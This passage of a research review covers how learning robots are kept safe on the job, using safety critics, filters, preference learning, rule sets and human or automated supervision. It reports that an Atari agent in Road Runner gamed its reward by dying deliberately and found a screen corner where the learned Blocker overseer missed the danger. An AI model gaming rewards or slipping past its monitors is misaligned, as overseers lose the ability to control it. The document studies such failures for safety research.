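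The critic needs examples of harm before the robot starts learning the task. The researchers collected them on purpose, by steering simulated robots into the nearest obstacle or by guiding a gripper towards a block with shaky movements until it knocked something over. They first trained the critic and the recovery policy on these examples, and performance was much worse without this step. They supplied 20,000 recorded steps for a simulated task of pulling out a block without toppling its neighbours, but 1,000 were enough for good results. An engineer could chip a few gears to collect examples of damage, but would need a dummy hand to collect examples of injury.

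The researchers scored each method by its ratio of successes to violations over all of training. In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times the next-best method's. They also tested it on a real da Vinci surgical research robot, which had to use images from an overhead camera to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching plastic obstacles. Recovery RL's ratio on this task was about three times the next-best method's, based on three training runs per method.

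Some violations still occur even when the ratio is good. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when they happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy had failed to prevent the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that a robot could instead call a human supervisor when the critic detects danger. They offer no formal guarantee, and the boundary the critic enforces shifts as it keeps learning.

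### A warning half a second ahead

*Recovery RL* hands over control completely when the risk is too high. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) uses a critic that predicts danger early enough for smaller corrections. They trained it for a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Such a robot may not fall until several steps after it scuffs a foot, so a filter that checks only the next instant can miss the danger.

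The critic learns from recorded runs. Each moment gets the label 1 if the robot was still upright $H$ steps later and 0 if it fell before then. As the policy improves, falls become rare, and a critic trained on recent data would gradually get worse at predicting them. Ju and colleagues store the unsafe moments separately and draw 80% of each training batch from them. Robots that learn on the job would need something similar, because their accidents should also become rarer.

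Five networks make the prediction, and the system gives more weight to the pessimistic ones. If the proposed action $u^0$ would lower the predicted safety too much, the filter corrects it to

$$u^* = u^0 + \frac{[\,c - a^\top u^0\,]_+}{\|a\|^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda_s}\; a.$$

The vector $a$ is the direction in which safety improves fastest, and $c$ is the level that $a^\top u$ must reach. The operator $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero, so safe actions don't change. $\sigma$ measures how much the five networks disagree, and $\lambda_s$ is a constant. Because $\sigma$ is in the denominator, the correction gets smaller when the networks disagree, which tends to happen in unfamiliar situations. Ju and colleagues set $\lambda_s$ to 1,000, so the effect is probably slight, but it means the "shield" can leave a corrected action short of $c$.

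Training also penalizes the policy when its action differs from the filter's corrected action, much as in *CBF-RL*, but here the filter stays on after training.

The researchers trained the robot on flat ground, then pushed it on flat and uneven ground. They compared their critic with the fall predictor from SafeFall, a system that switches a humanoid robot to a protective way of falling. On uneven ground, the new critic warned of a fall 25 steps (half a second) ahead on average, compared with 17 steps for SafeFall's predictor. The new critic classified 17.6% of unsafe episodes as safe, compared with 24.8% for SafeFall. It also raised more false alarms, in 6.1% of safe episodes compared with 1.3%. The paper reports an overall accuracy below 60% for both on this terrain, which is hard to reconcile with such low error rates, so the comparison is more useful than the individual figures.

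With a horizon of 25 steps, the robot coped better with strong pushes than with shorter horizons. At 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and became so cautious in unfamiliar situations that its interventions lowered the reward and sometimes the success rate. These tests were all in simulation, and Ju and colleagues leave fine-tuning on a real robot for later. A critic that misses about one unsafe episode in six would be a useful extra check on the gearbox arm, but the worker couldn't rely on it alone.

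### Hazards that no distance formula captures

Some harms are hard to express as a formula. For example, if a robot picks up an open bag of sweets by the wrong end, the sweets spill, but no distance between the gripper and the bag defines that mistake. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) built a filter for such cases that works from camera images. The filter, LatentCBF, applies a barrier condition to a network's internal, or latent, summary of the scene.

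1. The team records a robot arm handling the bag, and people label the images according to whether the sweets have spilled.
2. A world model learns to summarise each image as a list of numbers and to predict how an action will change it.
3. A second network learns a safety margin from the labels. It should be positive when the sweets are in the bag and negative when they have spilled.
4. RL inside the world model then approximates the reachability value $V$, and also trains a backup policy that acts as safely as possible.
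5. At work, the filter compares thousands of possible actions and chooses the one closest to the policy's proposal among those that keep enough of the safety value. It can check 7,600 in about 10 milliseconds. If none qualifies, the backup policy takes over.

The labels cause a problem in the third step because they record only "spilled" or "not spilled". An ordinary classifier therefore jumps from one answer to the other at the last moment, and the filter can't distinguish a slightly risky action from a very risky one. Nakamura and colleagues penalised steep changes in the margin during training. In a simulated driving test, this reduced the largest jumps by 86% without extra labels.

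They then tested the filter on a real arm. The policy had learned from a mixture of safe and unsafe demonstrations, so that it would often spill the sweets. The arm made 20 attempts with each method from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Safe, but never lifted the bag | Lifted without spilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches to the backup policy when the risk is high | 0% | 62% | 38% |
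| Makes the smallest safe change, without the smoothing | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF: makes the smallest safe change, with the smoothing | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, but two of them did so by leaving the bag on the table. LatentCBF guided the arm to a safer grip, which more than doubled the share of successful lifts. It still got stuck in 60% of attempts from one starting position, where it sometimes pushed the arm into situations the policy had not been trained on. Zero spills in 60 attempts per method is compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 5%. Nakamura and colleagues state that their filter has no formal safety guarantee because it relies on learned approximations throughout.

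The policy in this study did not change, as it would in a robot that learns at work. The safety critic was accurate only for movements like those in its training data, half of which came from attempts to do the task. When the researchers trained a version of the critic on the backup policy's movements alone and then had the arm lift the bag along a fixed unsafe path, the arm moved erratically and spilled the sweets in 20% of trials. If the gearbox arm learned a new way of seating gears, a filter like this would be applied to movements that were not in its training data. The engineer could retrain the filter along with the policy, but she would then lose the advantage of a safety layer she can test once and leave alone.

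This kind of filter also depends on people recognising failure in an image. A camera can show a chipped tooth only after the damage, and it may never show how hard the arm is pressing. Most people labelling a picture of the arm swinging over the tray while the worker's hands are elsewhere would see nothing wrong, because the picture doesn't show that she was about to reach in.

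## The case for learning what people expect

The swing over the tray breaks no safety limit, and only the worker knows that it gets in her way. Supporters of this view want the arm to learn such things from her while it learns the gear task, so that it works in a way she wants and can predict.

A robot that finds a better way of working can become harder for people to understand. In *Ethical Aspects and Challenges for Interactive Task Learning*, Scheutz imagines a robot that has been told to assemble a chest of drawers by following the manual. It finds shortcuts, does several steps at once and works faster than any human could. Partway through, its steps stop making sense to the person who taught it, and she finds it harder to judge whether it has understood the task.

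A robot might have to learn three things about what people expect. Goals and preferences are what people want from the job, including how much speed they would give up for more space to work. Unwanted side effects are things the robot does to its surroundings that nobody thought to forbid, such as dripping grease into the tray. Predictability is whether people can tell what the robot will do next. If the arm always withdrew to the right, as the worker likes, but sometimes paused for three seconds first, it would respect her preference but could still surprise her.

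### Working out what a correction was for

Sirius learns from a correction by copying it with extra weight. A robot can instead infer the person's goal and plan its own movements to achieve it. Inverse RL, the reverse of ordinary RL, starts from a person's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it.

Losey, in *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, treats each correction as a comparison. When the worker pushes the arm onto a new path, she picks that path over others she could have chosen. A common model of such choices gives the probability that a person with reward $R$ picks option $u$:

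$$P(u \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta R(u')}}$$

The sum covers all the options, and $\beta$ sets how reliably she picks the best one.

Suppose the tray is to the left of the shaft, and a demonstrator seats a gear and withdraws the arm to the right. This could be explained by a reward that gives a point for withdrawing to the right or by one that gives a point for keeping clear of the tray. If left and right are the only options and $\beta = 2$, each reward predicts the demonstrated path with probability 0.88, so the demonstration isn't evidence for one over the other.

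The next day, the worker moves the tray to the right. The arm withdraws to the right, over the tray, and she pushes the arm to the left. Someone who simply wanted the arm to go right would push it left with a probability of only 0.12. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each reward by the probability of her choice under that reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Evidence | Predicted by "withdraw to the right" | Predicted by "keep clear of the tray" | Probability of "keep clear of the tray" |
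|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 0.50 |
| Demonstration, tray on the left | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Correction, tray on the right | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Second correction of the same kind | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The calculation can only choose among the rewards on its list. If what the worker minds is the arm crossing her reach, "keep clear of the tray" still fits everything she has done, and the mistake will show only when she starts taking parts from a shelf instead. *User-Aligned Assessment of Agent Learning and Operation for Reliable Autonomy* (Saisubramanian, 2024) calls such a stand-in a proxy reward and warns that people may not discover it until the robot is at work. In a method Saisubramanian developed with two colleagues, the system explains the reward it has inferred so far, a human tester judges the explanations, and the system uses those judgments to update the probabilities.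 At the worker's bench, the system might show that it would let the arm pass in front of the shelf, and she could object before it happened.

*Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, by Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, compares corrections with demonstrations, ratings and rankings as ways to teach a robot. Corrections are efficient for small adjustments, but the teacher has to identify the error accurately, and her corrections don't fully show what she wants. Ratings such as "good" or "bad" are easy to give but don't show the robot what to do differently. Rankings can capture subtle preferences but are less informative when the options are similar or all bad. For instance, someone wearing a powered exoskeleton may struggle to compare two uncomfortable ways of walking.

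### Steering the learning towards the right behaviour

A correction can also make a policy worse, if the person pushes the wrong way or the robot reacts too strongly. Losey uses the mathematics of control engineering to study when this happens. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters, $\theta^*$ the unknown parameters of the policy the person wants, and $e = \theta - \theta^*$ the error. Training changes $\theta$ to reduce a loss $L$, which measures how badly the policy fits her teaching. With a step size of $\alpha$, the new error is

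$$e' = e - \alpha \nabla L(\theta).$$

Squaring both sides shows that the error shrinks if

$$\alpha \|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2 - 2\, e \cdot \nabla L(\theta) < 0.$$

Suppose $\theta$ is a single number, the clearance the arm keeps from the tray. It is 10 cm, and the worker wants 20 cm. She pushes the arm out to 22 cm, and the loss is half the squared difference between the arm's clearance and the one she showed. With a step size of $\alpha = 0.5$, one gradient step raises the clearance to 16 cm, which is 4 cm from what she wants. With $\alpha = 2$, it raises the clearance to 34 cm, which is 14 cm from what she wants and worse than before. If she instead bumps the arm inwards to 5 cm by accident, the update moves the clearance further from 20 cm whatever the step size.

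Nobody can check this condition while the robot is working, because it contains $\theta^*$, which the robot is trying to learn. Losey uses it to design loss functions that should reduce the error for as wide a range of human teaching as possible. Designers can also rule out some results in advance, such as policies that hit obstacles, which leaves fewer wrong results for the robot to learn.

The same approach applies to the arm's position. A 10 mm deviation from the demonstrated path shrinks to about 1 mm in ten steps if each step multiplies it by 0.8, but grows to 26 mm if each step multiplies it by 1.1. Losey's group shapes training to make deviations shrink, and one of its robots could keep hitting an air-hockey puck that arrived at varying speeds and angles. The worker would see the arm return to movements she has seen before. But if the demonstrations pass over the tray, the arm will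 return to that path just as reliably.

### Side effects that nobody mentioned

Engineers often judge a robot by how well it does its task, which can hide what else it does. Saisubramanian's example is a cleaning robot that leaves the floor spotless and sprays water on the power sockets. She describes three steps for dealing with side effects that people discover after deployment:

1. The system gathers reports of the side effect, which can come from different kinds of human feedback.
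2. It learns a model that predicts the side effect in situations nobody has reported yet.
3. It plans the robot's actions to avoid the side effect without significantly harming the task.

The model may need to account for earlier events. For example, the worker might mind the arm passing over the tray only if it has just withdrawn, because she takes the withdrawal as her cue to reach in. A table that scores each action in each situation would not capture this, so for such cases Saisubramanian and her colleagues use a finite state machine, which keeps track of what has happened so far.

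One of their planning methods puts the task first and avoiding side effects second. Suppose the arm can fetch the next gear by three routes, which take 3.0, 3.2 and 3.6 seconds and have a 60%, 10% and 0% chance of disturbing the worker. If the engineer accepts a delay of up to 10%, the arm takes the 3.2-second route. A worker who never wanted to be disturbed would have to persuade the engineer to accept a longer delay.

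The three steps suit side effects that people can tolerate at least once, but not injuries such as burns, because somebody has to experience the problem and report it. Saisubramanian also notes that updating a robot to improve its performance can create new side effects, and that people can't be expected to report everything again each time. She proposes that robots monitor themselves for safety violations and choose a quick way to recover. Her paper summarises methods and reports no test results, so it doesn't show how many complaints such a model would need.

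### Moving the way people have seen it move

People can predict a robot better when it moves as they have seen it move before. Sheidlower, Bethel and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining In-distribution States*, tested a method based on this idea, called IODA. They assume that when a robot is in an unfamiliar situation, people expect it to do what it did in the most similar situation they have watched. IODA therefore stores the situations from those earlier runs in a set $D$. When a detector judges the current situation $s$ to be unlike anything in $D$, the robot makes the movement

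$$a = \pi^*\Big(\arg\min_{s' \in D} d(s, s')\Big),$$

where $d$ measures how different two situations are. In other words, the policy $\pi^*$ acts as if the robot were in the closest familiar situation.

Eighteen people watched a robot arm carry a cup of beads, which stood in for water. They then had to "water" five flowers evenly by tilting the cup while the arm carried it past. The arm's policy had learned to avoid spilling, so tilting the cup put the arm in a situation that participants had never seen it handle. Each person tried three versions of the robot, in varying order. One used the original policy, one stopped moving whenever beads were pouring out, and one used IODA.

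The original policy tended to move the cup away from the participant once it tilted. IODA kept the cup on roughly its usual path, matched people's expectations best and surprised them least. People also poured much more accurately with IODA than with the original policy. They did slightly better with IODA than with the version that stopped during a spill, though the evidence for that difference is weak. Many participants had to work out the stopping rule by trial and error, even though it is a sensible rule for a robot that carries drinks.

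Participants who said the robot had matched their expectations also poured more accurately. But they answered after the task, so some may have judged the robot more kindly because the pouring had gone well. Thirteen of the 18 participants were aged 18 to 24, and each person did the task only once per version.

IODA is predictable because it ignores part of the real situation. That helped when people wanted to pour, but a robot that carried on as usual while spilling hot tea would be dangerous. The robot's policy also stayed fixed throughout. If the gearbox arm kept learning, $D$ would soon contain movements from old policies, and the worker's expectations would be out of date too.

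### Teaching a robot tutor in the classroom

A robot can also learn social behaviour on the job from someone who approves its actions. In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019) taught a small humanoid robot to tutor children aged 8 to 10 in two English primary schools. The children played a touchscreen game about which animals eat what. The robot had 655 possible actions, which included encouraging the children, reminding them of the rules and moving an animal towards its food.

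At first, the teacher, a psychology PhD student, chose every action. The system learned from her choices and began to suggest actions, which she could confirm, cancel or replace. If she did nothing, the robot carried out the suggested action after a short delay. After 25 children and just over three hours of teaching, the researchers let the robot tutor another 25 children on its own. A third group of 25 had a passive robot that only gave the initial instructions.

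The robot working alone used only actions that the teacher had demonstrated, and timed each kind much as she had, though it used some at different rates. Children with either active robot found more correct pairings of animal and food than those with the passive one. But all three groups improved by similar amounts on a knowledge test, so the social behaviour had no measurable effect on learning. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the learned behaviour with a hand-designed or random policy, which might have done as well.

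The teacher was not accepting a larger share of the system's suggestions by the end, although she reported that the work had become easier. In the first minute of a game with the 23rd child, the system made eight suggestions and she confirmed two. She could check suggestions at that rate, but nobody could approve every movement of an arm that makes ten movements a second. The worker at the gearbox bench might instead approve larger choices, such as which way the arm withdraws.

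### Letting people see what the robot has learned

If the worker knew what the arm had inferred about her, she could give it more useful corrections. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 135 people in a browser game. Each player commanded three simulated scouts crossing a dangerous map. The scouts had to balance saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources. Only the player knew how important each goal was. In each round, every scout proposed a route, and the player accepted or rejected it.

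The scouts' algorithm inferred from each answer that the routes the player accepted probably fitted her priorities better than those she rejected. It also drew inferences from her choice of that answer over others, because a helpful player would choose answers that taught the scouts something.

One group saw only the proposals. A second also saw a brief reason, such as saving time, and a third saw the proposals, the reason and what the scout was willing to sacrifice. The researchers measured how well the scouts' ranking of the goals matched the true one, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what unrelated rankings would give. The scouts scored about 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones. If no goals tie, those scores correspond to putting about 60%, 70% and 75% of the pairs of goals in the right order.

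Players who saw only proposals got no better at judging the scouts' priorities as the game went on. Both kinds of explanation helped, and full ones helped more. So watching a robot for longer may not be enough to understand what it is trying to do. The explanations made no significant difference to trust, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination. The researchers also assigned the players their priorities, and a robot would have more trouble learning from a worker who has never put her own into words.

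### Rules in plain language

Some expectations are so widely shared that a robot shouldn't have to learn them from each worker. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use "semantic safety" for common-sense limits too numerous to list, such as keeping soft toys off a hot stove. In their approach, the model that controls a robot checks instructions against a set of written rules, called a "constitution".

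To produce rules, a vision-language model suggests a hazard, such as a small child next to the robot, to add to a photograph of an ordinary room, and a separate image generator adds it. The vision-language model then proposes instructions for the scene, some of them harmful, and writes rules to prevent the harm. The researchers tested the generated sets of rules, called constitutions, on ASIMOV, a set of safety questions based on such images and on hospital injury reports. With the best generated constitution, the model agreed with human judgements 84.3% of the time, more often than with human-written rules or no rules. Automatically amending another constitution raised its score from 68.7% to 80.6%.

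A supervisor could read such a constitution and add "don't pass over the tray while someone is filling it". Rules have to fit local laws, cultures and workplaces, so Sermanet and colleagues don't propose a universal constitution. They also acknowledge that people differ on what is desirable.

A rule helps only if the model recognises when it applies. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests this with the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark, which adds videos and limits specific to a robot's body. The main results are for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and smaller models from the same companies. Newer models have since replaced the first three.

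| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury from a written description | 92.3% correct, average of the three large models |
| Judge whether an action makes an injury more or less likely | 74% correct, top score |
| Judge how severe the injury would be after the action | 66% correct, top score |
| Find the last moment to prevent an injury in a video, within half a second | 56% of videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
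| Point only to objects that meet the robot's stated limits | Limits violated in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

The models did well with dangers described in words but were much worse at applying that knowledge to visual input. Half a second also matters on the bench, because an arm moving at 0.8 m/s covers 40 cm in that time, but the smaller models that are fast enough to run on a robot generally did worse. Extra training on 200 examples gave one of Google's robotics models the lowest violation rate of any model tested, so some of these faults are fairly easy to reduce.

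Google has since reported progress in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, which calls the new model the company's safest and claims significant gains in following safety instructions and in tests of proximity to people. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests how a model coordinates safety measures and resolves uncertainty. These are Google's claims about its own products.

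Other researchers question what such tests measure. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that rule-following and yes-or-no questions don't adequately show whether a model understands a hazard. Their alternative has 1,092 tasks based on a single moment and 540 that unfold over time. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) adds that resetting the scene after each test doesn't show that a robot could physically recover from a mistake. All these tests concern hazards that most people would recognise, whereas someone still has to notice the worker's habit with the tray before anyone can write a rule about it.

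### Whose expectations?

Suppose the day worker wants the arm to withdraw to the right, and the left-handed night worker wants it to withdraw to the left. An arm that averaged their corrections might come straight back, which neither wants. Baraka and colleagues warn that a robot may get conflicting feedback from different people, or from one person whose attention varies. Gombolay's *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability* cites a 1992 study of pilots who flew the same task so differently that it was more practical to learn a separate policy from each.

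Gombolay proposes learning what everyone has in common from all the data, and learning each person's style separately. In a test with a table-tennis robot, this matched people's wishes better than training a separate model for each user. The gearbox arm could load the current worker's preferences at the start of each shift. This doesn't help if both workers are at the bench together, and Scheutz finds no good answer to whose orders a robot should follow in a group.

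People also adapt to the robot. After the swing startles her, the worker waits for the arm to stop before she reaches into the tray. Later recordings show nobody reaching in while the arm moves, and nobody correcting the swing. A system that treats silence as approval, as the robot tutor's did, would count the swing as acceptable. More observation can't solve this because she now works around the fault, so the robot would have to ask her, or explain what it has inferred and let her disagree.

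Asking people has its own problems. Gombolay accuses researchers of assuming a "spherical human", an oversimplified model of a person. People do things differently from how they say they do them, and experts often can't put their reasoning into rules. People can also get worse at teaching a robot if they can only watch its attempts. Some of his remedies adjust for the teacher's faults, such as compensating for someone who always corrects too late. Others show teachers how to teach better, or use policies simple enough for them to inspect. But he reports that explanations help some people and hinder others, and that interactive robot learning has yet to move from laboratories into homes and workplaces.

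Scheutz worries that people may teach a robot something harmful. A teacher may be malicious, careless or unaware of a danger, or may leave out a rule that seems too obvious to state. He imagines a rescue robot that has learned to report wounded people and injures an unhurt person so that it can make a report. He argues that spoken instruction, unlike data alone, lets people teach the relevant norms along with the task. He also wants safeguards in the robot's design that can override a teacher, because a machine that followed instructions blindly would be "a recipe for disaster".

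A factory could let the worker teach the arm where to withdraw and how much room to leave, while only an engineer could change its force limits. A worker in a hurry then couldn't teach it to push harder, but she could still teach it to save time by swinging through a colleague's space. Scheutz also points out that if connected robots share what they learn, teaching one teaches them all, so the factory would have to decide whether robots at other people's benches should adopt her preferences.

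## Can a human supervisor catch mistakes in time?

Even a robot arm that has learned the worker's habits will sometimes do the wrong thing, and most on-the-job learning relies on a person to stop the arm when it does. That person has to notice the mistake, decide to act and take control before the arm does harm.

### How far the arm moves in two seconds

Liu and colleagues built Sirius, a system that trains a robot on an operator's takeovers. They observed that their operator stepped in, on average, about two seconds after the robot started to go wrong, and by then it had made roughly 15 more movements. An arm moving at 0.25 m/s travels 0.5 m in two seconds. At 1 m/s it travels 2 m, which is further than most bench-top arms can reach. It then needs more distance to stop.

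A supervisor can't react fast enough to keep the arm from hitting someone half a metre away, or to prevent a pinched finger or a chipped gear tooth. A gear 1 cm above the shaft, coming down at 0.25 m/s, reaches it in 0.04 seconds. She can catch mistakes that take several seconds to cause trouble, such as a gear gripped askew or a part on its way to the wrong bin. The faster hazards need automatic limits on speed and force.

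Someone with her hand on a stop button might react faster. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) assume in *Trial without Error* that a person needs at least 0.1 seconds to judge what she sees. Even in 0.1 seconds, an arm moving at 1 m/s covers 10 cm. The factory could slow the arm to 5 cm/s while it learns, so that it moves only 10 cm in two seconds, but a job that used to take 15 seconds might then take more than a minute.

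Slow reactions also affect what the robot learns, because Sirius excludes from training only the last 15 actions, about two seconds, before the operator steps in. If a tired operator takes four seconds to react, the first two seconds of the mistake stay in the data as ordinary robot work.

### Watching a robot that rarely fails

Liu and colleagues designed Sirius so that a person must watch the robot constantly, because they trusted a person more than the robot to decide when it needed help. They acknowledge that, because each task had only one operator, the results may reflect that person's skill, familiarity with the system and tolerance for risk.

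The supervisor's job also becomes more monotonous as the robot improves. If the gearbox arm makes one serious mistake in 200 gears, at 15 seconds per gear, she waits 50 minutes between mistakes on average. If it makes one in 2,000, she can watch for a whole shift and see none, but she still has to react within two seconds when one comes.

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen et al., 2022) cites human-factors research to argue that people can't effectively focus on many robots at once and are prone to fatigue. A small experiment in *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) supports the first point. Ten people supervised three simulated arms that were threading rings over cylinders. The arms completed an average of 5.1 tasks per session when participants had to watch all three and decide when to step in, and 9.2 when the arms asked for help, even though participants were playing a card-matching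 game between requests.

The sessions lasted only 350 time steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about fatigue. It also didn't test the most important case for the gearbox bench, in which one person watches one nearly reliable arm for eight hours.

### Training a network to replace the overseer

Saunders and colleagues tried to relieve the overseer by training a network to imitate her decisions. They tested this on three Atari games, counting certain outcomes as catastrophes, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

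1. A person watched an RL agent play a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever it was about to cause a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty.
2. A network called the Blocker learned from this record which actions to block. The researchers set its threshold to miss as few catastrophes as possible, at the price of more false alarms.
3. The Blocker replaced the person permanently, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

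In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent learned to play well without causing any catastrophes, while agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game.

The results were worse in Road Runner, where the agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level. The first Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found a corner of the screen where the Blocker didn't recognise the danger. The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker and found that some had the wrong labels. They spent twenty minutes correcting the labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20, but not to zero. The human overseers were two of the researchers, yet their mistakes had still made the Blocker much less reliable.

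The Pong experiments also showed why a robot that keeps learning needs permanent oversight. When an agent received penalties for catastrophes but nobody blocked its actions, it never stopped causing them. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The researchers attribute this to forgetting, because an agent that avoids catastrophes stops getting reminders of how bad they are. Its attempts became much rarer only when they switched learning off. If the gearbox arm is still learning, a month without accidents is therefore weak evidence that it no longer needs a supervisor.

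The researchers estimate the labour with a simple formula:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person takes to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to a little over four hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid most catastrophes, $\rho$ would have been about 100,000, and a person would have had to watch for 110 days to train the same Blocker. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, the estimate is at least a year.

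If the supervisor at the gearbox bench spends 15 seconds watching each gear and the arm attempts a dangerously hard push once in 100 gears, collecting 120 examples of such pushes would take 50 hours. At one push in 10,000 gears, it would take 5,000 hours, or more than 600 shifts. A blocker therefore takes much longer to build for a safer robot. The method also requires a task slow enough for a person to intervene, and in these games the agent could always avoid a catastrophe at the last moment.

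*UniIntervene++* (2026) applies the idea to RL on real robots. Its intervention agent decides when to take over, what to do and when to hand back control, while a person remains available as a backup. The agent learns alongside the robot's policy, so an engineer would have to check two changing systems.

### Letting the robot ask for help

ThriftyDAgger takes the decision about timing away from the person in a different way. The robot asks for help when its situation is either unfamiliar or risky. It measures unfamiliarity by how much several policies disagree, as in the work on HG-DAgger. The risk of an action $a$ in situation $s$ is

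$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat Q(s,a),$$

where $\hat Q$ is a learned estimate of the chance of completing the task, with later success counting for less. The user sets a budget, such as 1%. The robot then asks for help when either measure is in the top 1% of what it has seen so far. It takes control back only when its proposed action is close to the person's and the risk has fallen well below the level that triggered the request, which prevents control from switching back and forth.

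In a simulated ring task, the trained robot succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, in which the person decides when to step in. Without either the novelty measure or the risk measure, it succeeded in 49. With help available, the trained robot succeeded in all 20 attempts. The difference from HG-DAgger was smaller on a real surgical research robot that had to route a cable around pegs, which succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts, compared with 10 for HG-DAgger.

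But the risk measure covers only failure at the task. The arm's swing over the tray would soon stop being new, and it usually ends with a seated gear, so nothing would prompt the arm to ask for help.

### Sixteen robots and one supervisor

One person can look after several robots if the robots ask for help. Fleet-DAgger is a family of methods for deciding which robot gets help first. The version that worked best gives priority to stuck robots, then to the most uncertain ones, then to those most likely to get stuck. At first, though, it leaves stuck robots waiting so that people can spend their time on more useful teaching.

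Hoque, Chen and colleagues simulated 100 robots with 10 supervisors. Their method achieved up to 8.8 times as much reward per unit of human effort as the alternatives. However, the supervisors were algorithms, and the researchers assumed that supervisors always know what every robot is doing and can switch between robots instantly. In a physical test, two people helped four robot arms push blocks, and the method's advantage was small.

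Real supervisors also have to deal with queues. Suppose 16 arms, as many as in the fleet that AgiBot trained for Learning While Deploying, share one supervisor. Each request takes her one minute on average, including the time to work out what has gone wrong. Requests come at random, their lengths vary, and an arm stands still until she has dealt with it. A standard queueing calculation then gives these averages:

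| Each arm works between requests for | Supervisor busy | Wait before she starts helping | Arms standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 26% of the time | 19 seconds | 0.3 |
| 30 minutes | 50% | 49 seconds | 0.9 |
| 20 minutes | 71% | 1 minute 36 seconds | 1.8 |
| 10 minutes | 98% | 5 minutes 22 seconds | 6.2 |

Some requests have to wait even when the supervisor is free three-quarters of the time, because two arms sometimes need help at once. Waits grow quickly once each arm needs help more than about twice an hour. If every arm needed her for one minute in every 16, she would have no spare time.

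The people in the ThriftyDAgger experiment could not have supervised 16 robots. Supervising three arms took about half of their time, so at the same rate six would have taken all of it. Those arms were still learning a difficult task, and a mature policy would need help less often. But even a 19-second wait is too long when a hazard develops in two seconds. A shared supervisor can get robots working again but can't be relied on to protect the worker beside them.

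### Alarms that miss and alarms that cry wolf

A failure detector monitors the robot continuously and raises an alarm when an attempt seems to be going wrong. It isn't subject to boredom, as a human supervisor can be, but it can miss failures and raise false alarms.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents MIND, a detector that looks for signs of failure in the policy network's internal activity. MIND breaks this activity into features and labels them, for example "gripper closing next" and "gripper near the bowl". If the first is active without the second, MIND can report that the policy is about to close the gripper too early, so the supervisor knows what to correct.

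In simulation, MIND caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. It did worse on a real robot, raising false alarms in 13% of successful attempts. In those real-robot tests, it scored a failed attempt as more suspicious than a successful one 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The uncertainty range for the 84% figure was wide, from 64% to 100%, because the robot had rarely failed.

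Suppose the gearbox arm fails on 1% of the 1,920 gears it handles in a shift. At the error rates from simulation, the detector would catch about 19 failures and raise 57 false alarms, so three in four alarms would be false. At the real robot's false-alarm rate, there would be about 247 false alarms, or one every two minutes. A supervisor might well start to ignore the alarms.

In simulation, the alarm also typically came ten steps after the failure began. For an arm that makes ten movements a second, that is a one-second delay on top of the person's two seconds. It makes more sense for the alarm to stop the arm first and then call the person, if stopping is safe. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a 2026 work on such monitors, notes that its detectors recognise failures as they happen instead of predicting them, and that combining detectors can add false alarms.

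Acting on an alarm may not help, even when the alarm is accurate. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the state of a simulated robot at many points in each attempt, then replayed the rest of the attempt from those points with different responses. Of 66 failed attempts by one VLA, only 14 contained a point from which carrying on had a reasonable chance of success. When the robot could also pause, let go and back away before continuing, the number rose to 34. In other conditions, the same manoeuvre made success less likely.

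They also calculated when stopping the robot and starting again saves time. Even a detector that spotted every failure immediately would lose more time to unnecessary restarts than it saved if it raised false alarms in more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. The calculation covers only time, and every failure in the data was a timeout. A factory would accept far more false alarms if each correct alarm prevented an injury, but it would have to know that the alarms came early enough to do so.

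### Dangers the robot can't distinguish

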